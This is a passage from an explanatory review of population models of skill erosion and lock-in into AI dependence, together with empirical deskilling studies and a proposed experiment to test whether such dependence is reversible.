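Either strong crowding or enough random switching removes the lock-in. At the strength of imitation used in the main simulations, the lock-in disappears if people switch at random more than about 2.3% of the times they reconsider. Allowing random switching is a stricter test than Huang and Vishnoi's variants, in which people who delegated everything never stopped.

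The number of stable states also depends on the form of the crowding term. If c = 1 and crowding is proportional to x, there is only one stable state for each value of b. If crowding grows with the square of x, it stays small until many people use AI, and there can be two stable states again. The population then tips from working alone to partial use of AI. If crowding grows with the square root of x, the population can tip from partial to nearly complete use.

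### When each person has their own skill

People who work alone are usually more skilled than people who use AI, a difference that the average skill doesn't show. The size of the gap depends on ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people switch between working alone and using AI. If ρ is small, people switch many times before their skill changes much, so everyone has roughly the average skill. If ρ is large, the two groups' skills diverge.

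Suppose half the population uses AI and η = 0, so the average skill is 50%. If ρ = 1, people who work alone have an average skill of 75% and AI users have 25%. Someone choosing whom to copy compares the earnings from AI with 75% instead of 50%, so working alone looks better than the population average would suggest. In general, the average skill of people who work alone is

1 − (1 − η)x / (1 + ρ)

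Tracking individual skills therefore divides the feedback from skill loss by 1 + ρ and leaves crowding unchanged. The table shows this for the example with c = 0.25.

| Ratio ρ | Feedback from skill loss | Feedback minus crowding | Two stable states if b is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.325 and 0.925 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.79 and 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.88 and 0.97 |
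| above 2.76 | below 0.27 | below 0.016 | never |

At ρ = 1, the range of b with two stable states is 0.17 wide instead of 0.60. Frigerio and colleagues checked this by simulating 4,000 people, raising b slowly and then lowering it, and the jumps occurred close to the predicted values.

To estimate ρ for a real skill, one needs the skill's half-life without practice and how long a person's choice to use AI persists. ρ is about 0.7 times the persistence time divided by the half-life. If the half-life is 50 days and people decide afresh every day, ρ is about 0.014, and the population behaves almost as if everyone had the average skill. If choices persist for about 200 days, ρ reaches 2.76 and the lock-in in this example disappears.

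This result depends on how people decide. In the model, they copy others who earn more, even though an AI user who copies an expert will earn only what their own eroded skill allows. Suppose people instead compared what they themselves would earn with and without AI. With b = 0.6 and c = 0.25, someone with no skill earns nothing alone and at least 0.35 with AI, while an expert earns 1 alone and at most 0.6 with AI. Neither would switch, however persistent their habits. Individual skill would then trap people one by one, much as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, instead of loosening a collective trap. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule could change the dynamics. Real people probably do some of both, since they see their colleagues' results but also notice when they can no longer do a task themselves.

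### A locked-in society and a divided one

A society having two stable states is different from its people falling into two groups. Frigerio and colleagues show this with three simulated populations in which, according to their equations, 40% of people use AI and the average skill is 60%. When ρ is 0.03, most people's skill is within about 10 percentage points of the average. When ρ is about 3, their formula for the distribution puts 26% of people below 10% of full skill and 46% above 90%.

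Crowding is strong in all three populations (c = 1.2), so each has only one stable level of AI use and no tipping point. In the divided population, people keep moving between the skilled and unskilled groups. A survey that finds separate clusters of skilled and unskilled people is therefore not evidence that society has two stable states. Conversely, a society stuck in heavy AI use might have hardly any skill differences, because nearly everyone has lost the skill.

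Frequent switching between working alone and using AI keeps people's skills similar but leaves the collective feedback strong, while persistent habits weaken the feedback but divide the population, so a measure against one problem can worsen the other. Making AI outputs more varied can also make dependence harder to reverse in this model, because it reduces the crowding that discourages AI use. At ρ = 1, lowering c from 0.25 to 0.10 moves the value of b at which people adopt AI only from 0.96 to 0.95, but lowers the value at which they give it up from 0.79 to 0.65. Helping AI users keep some skill works better. In the example with c = 0.25, the second stable state disappears if they retain at least 73% of full skill when ρ is close to 0, or 47% when ρ is 1.

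### The speed of relearning

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) studies nearly the same model, but lets people relearn a skill at a different rate than they lose it. In the simplest version, which has no crowding or random switching, a population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1, because only then do people earn more with AI than as experts. Without skill loss, people would stop using AI as soon as b fell below 1.

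Skill loss makes dependence on AI harder to reverse. If everyone has relied on AI long enough to lose all skill, a person who starts working alone, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, earns almost nothing at first but improves with practice. The holdout may return to AI at any time, but until then AI users may copy them. The population returns to working alone if, on average, more than one AI user copies each holdout before the holdout returns to AI. Lambiotte proved that this happens exactly when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time they work alone, is greater than b.

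Suppose people reconsider about once a week and someone who practises regains half the missing skill in about three and a half weeks. With the strength of imitation that Lambiotte uses, if b is 0.6, a holdout's average skill is 0.26 and each holdout wins over only 0.57 others. If b is 0.25, holdouts last longer, their average skill is 0.34, and each wins over 1.16 others. The threshold is b = 0.32, so between 0.32 and 1 the population can stay in either state.

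Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold of return to 0.49. The speed at which people lose skill doesn't affect this threshold, because a holdout starts from zero. Lambiotte tested this with 10,000 unskilled AI users and 20 holdouts. The holdouts stopped succeeding at about the same value of b whether skills eroded slowly or four times as fast.

Faster erosion makes it easier to tip into dependence, however. At b = 0.6, the unstable state between the two stable ones has 71% of people using AI if skills erode at half the relearning rate, and 48% if they erode at twice that rate. This state marks the basin boundary only for populations whose skills have already adjusted to their behaviour. In other populations, the outcome also depends on who has the skill. Suppose 70% of people use AI, b is 0.6, and the average skill is 60%, with each person either fully skilled or unskilled.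 If everyone who works alone is skilled, along with 43% of AI users, the population returns to working alone. If 20% of those who work alone and 77% of AI users are skilled, everyone ends up using AI.

A skilled person who works alone has about three times as much influence on the outcome as a skilled AI user, whose skill is eroding. In the simulations with 70% initial adoption, the best rule based on average skill correctly predicted the outcome in about 86% of runs. Equations that tracked AI users and non-users separately, including the spread of skill within each group, were correct in about 97%. A government that tracked only AI adoption and average skill could therefore misjudge which basin its society was in.

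### A temporary advantage

Lambiotte also tested whether a temporary change has a permanent effect. In this version, people choose at random 2% of the times they reconsider, and there are two stable states if b is between 0.48 and 0.82. The simulated population began at b = 0.6 with almost everyone working alone. Then b rose to 1.2, as it might if an AI company offered very low prices, and later returned to 0.6.

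Counting one unit of time as a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect in any of 20 runs. After a 16-week boost, 6 of the 20 populations stayed with AI, and after a 17-week boost all of them did. The critical duration was about 37 weeks when skills eroded at a quarter of the original rate and 11 weeks when they eroded four times as fast. The dependence shows hysteresis but is not strictly irreversible, because everyone in the model can relearn the skill, and a population that has tipped will go back if b stays below 0.48 for long enough.

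Lambiotte suggests training people who return to working alone, which would raise the threshold of return. AI tools that keep users mentally engaged would slow the loss of skill, but in this model slower loss doesn't make returning easier if skill still eventually falls to zero. If these tools stop the decline at a floor, a holdout starts with some skill. When imitation is weak and ρ is 0.4, the formula of Frigerio and colleagues implies that a floor of 50% raises the threshold of return from 0.29 to 0.64. It therefore matters whether engaged users lose skill more slowly or settle at a higher level, and a short experiment can't distinguish the two.

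Both papers derive the same condition for two stable states in the limit of weak imitation. Lambiotte also found two stable states when people copied only those who earned more than they did. But the range of b with two stable states shrinks if AI work also benefits from the user's skill. In one example, its width falls from 0.24 when none of the user's skill carries over to work with AI to 0.05 when 40% does.

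### What produces lock-in in other models

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model two abilities, reasoning and accumulated knowledge, that support each other. AI can strengthen or weaken this support. If it weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears in a fold. This requires the weakening, in the limit of very capable AI, to be at least 1.234 times the original contribution, so reasoning would then reduce knowledge.

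In Jolakoski and colleagues' main example, the fold comes after a long, smooth decline. At the fold, the equations give scores of about 51 for reasoning and 33 for knowledge on an IQ-like scale, compared with 88 and 105 in the equilibrium without AI. Past the fold, no equilibrium with positive knowledge is left, so the model has no second state in which people could be stuck. Jolakoski and colleagues varied the strength of AI's effects instead of estimating it, and they describe the thresholds as conditional on those choices.

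Ricard Solé and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, model AI use as an epidemic in which people can be uncoupled from AI, coupled to it or dependent on it. According to Frigerio and colleagues, the model has two stable states because it combines the social spread of AI use with changes in people's unaided thinking. This combination resembles Wang's model, in which AI use spreads faster as human support weakens.

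Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, assumes the payoffs that produce lock-in and does not solve an equation for skill. One of Hila's games is a prisoner's dilemma, in which accepting AI output without checking it is each person's best choice whatever others do, although everyone would be better off if all checked. This game has only one equilibrium, so there would be no hysteresis. People would start checking if an employer or regulator made it worthwhile, and stop if the incentive went away. Hila also assumes that each user benefits more as the number of users grows, and that people who abstain fall behind once most others delegate. That feedback can create a second stable state if it is strong enough, but its strength would have to be measured.

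### What studies of AI users have found

All these models need evidence that AI use lowers people's unaided ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 points with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

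This is the most worrying of the studies, because it concerns a skill that doctors already had and that affects patients. But the patients were different in the two periods, and other things, such as the doctors' workload, may also have changed. The study also had no phase in which AI was withdrawn. The date of an examination determined whether doctors used AI, so those whose skill was fading could not respond by using it more. A threshold requires that feedback.

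*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints prepared with teachers, or without AI. They all then took an exam without help. Compared with students who had no AI, those who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those who used the tutor scored 127% higher in practice, and their exam scores did not differ significantly.

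The students were tested on what they had just practised, so the 17% measures how much less they learned, not the loss of a skill they already had. The comparison between the two forms of GPT-4 is strong evidence that the harm depends on how people use AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better on the quiz than those who delegated the coding. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the programmers chose how to use the assistant.

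Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension in randomised experiments. People performed better while they had AI help, but without it they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had not had help. A single test soon after the help ended can't show whether they had lost skill or were only temporarily less motivated.

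The longest follow-up concerns an older technology, satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, retested 13 drivers after three years and found that those who had used GPS more in the meantime had a steeper decline in spatial memory. With 13 people and no random assignment, this evidence is only suggestive.

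The randomised studies show that some kinds of AI use reduce learning or later unaided performance, and the Polish study suggests that experts may lose skill too. None compared enough levels of AI use to look for a threshold or removed AI for long enough to see whether the skill came back. They support the assumption that skill declines, which all the models with skill loss share, but they don't support the existence of the second stable state.

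### How fast people regain lost skills

Psychologists have studied forgetting without practice much more than relearning. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations on average after more than a year without practice. The typical person then did about as well as someone in the bottom tenth had done at the end of training. The size of this loss doesn't show how long relearning would take.

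Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, measured relearning on himself in 1885. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, then timed how long he took to relearn them. After a month, relearning took about a fifth less time than the original learning. Psychologists call this difference "savings". It shows that some memory can remain even when people can't recall the material unaided.

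In both population models, someone who has lost a skill relearns it no faster than a beginner at the same level learns it. If savings (the time saved when relearning something) apply to professional skills, returning is easier than the models imply. With weak imitation and ρ = 0.4, relearning in a fifth less time would raise Lambiotte's threshold of return from 0.29 to about 0.33, and relearning twice as fast would raise it to 0.44. Relearning syllables is a poor guide to relearning medicine or programming, though, and experienced professionals may save much more time.

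Relearning could also be slower than first learning, for example if the teachers have retired or a hospital no longer schedules examinations without AI. These obstacles have more to do with institutions than with memory, so laboratory studies of individuals would miss them. The threshold of return in Lambiotte's model depends on how fast people relearn skills, not how fast they lose them, so the most useful missing measurement is how quickly experienced people recover their skills after working with AI.

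### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have to take AI away from randomly chosen people after they had used it to different degrees. Researchers could assign people to use AI for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their tasks for a year, and test them without AI every few months. They would then withdraw AI from a random half of each group and keep testing everyone. Finally, they would give everyone free access and see what they chose to do.

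The pattern after the first year could not establish a threshold, since even a steep decline in skill between two levels of AI use could be fully reversible. The withdrawal phase is more informative. If everyone who stopped using AI caught up with the people who had never used it, the loss would be reversible for individuals. If people who had used AI above some level stopped improving well short of full recovery, that would suggest a second stable state in skill itself. Neither population model has such a state, because practice always restores skill in both.

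The final phase tests the feedback from skill to behaviour, which creates the lock-in in these models. Researchers should randomly vary the length of the withdrawal, for example from one month to a year. If there is a basin boundary, people who have regained little skill when they return to free choice will go back to AI and lose the skill they had regained, while those who have recovered enough will stay independent. If people's choices don't depend on how much skill they have regained, this particular lock-in does not exist.

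The follow-up would need to last longer than a slow recovery. If half of the remaining gap closes every 50 days, 94% of the original gap closes in 200 days. If recovery is four times slower, that takes more than two years.

The experiment would also need many participants. Suppose AI use has lowered skill by half a standard deviation. To distinguish full recovery from 80% recovery, researchers must detect a remaining difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, they need about 1,570 people in each of the two groups. If they also test everyone's skill before the experiment, and scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8, about 560 people per group are enough.

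A test for collective lock-in would have to randomise whole workplaces or schools rather than individuals, because people in the same workplace copy one another. Researchers could copy Lambiotte's simulation by making AI free in different workplaces for two, four or eight months, then restoring the old price and tracking AI use and unaided skill for several years. If there is only one stable state, AI use should return to its old level after every subsidy, though perhaps more slowly after a long one. If there are two, it should return after short subsidies but stay high after long ones, with few workplaces settling in between.

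AI will probably keep improving during a trial of several years, so a workplace might keep using it only because the product has improved. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the same version of the AI throughout, or by comparing each workplace with others that had the same AI at the same price but never received the subsidy.
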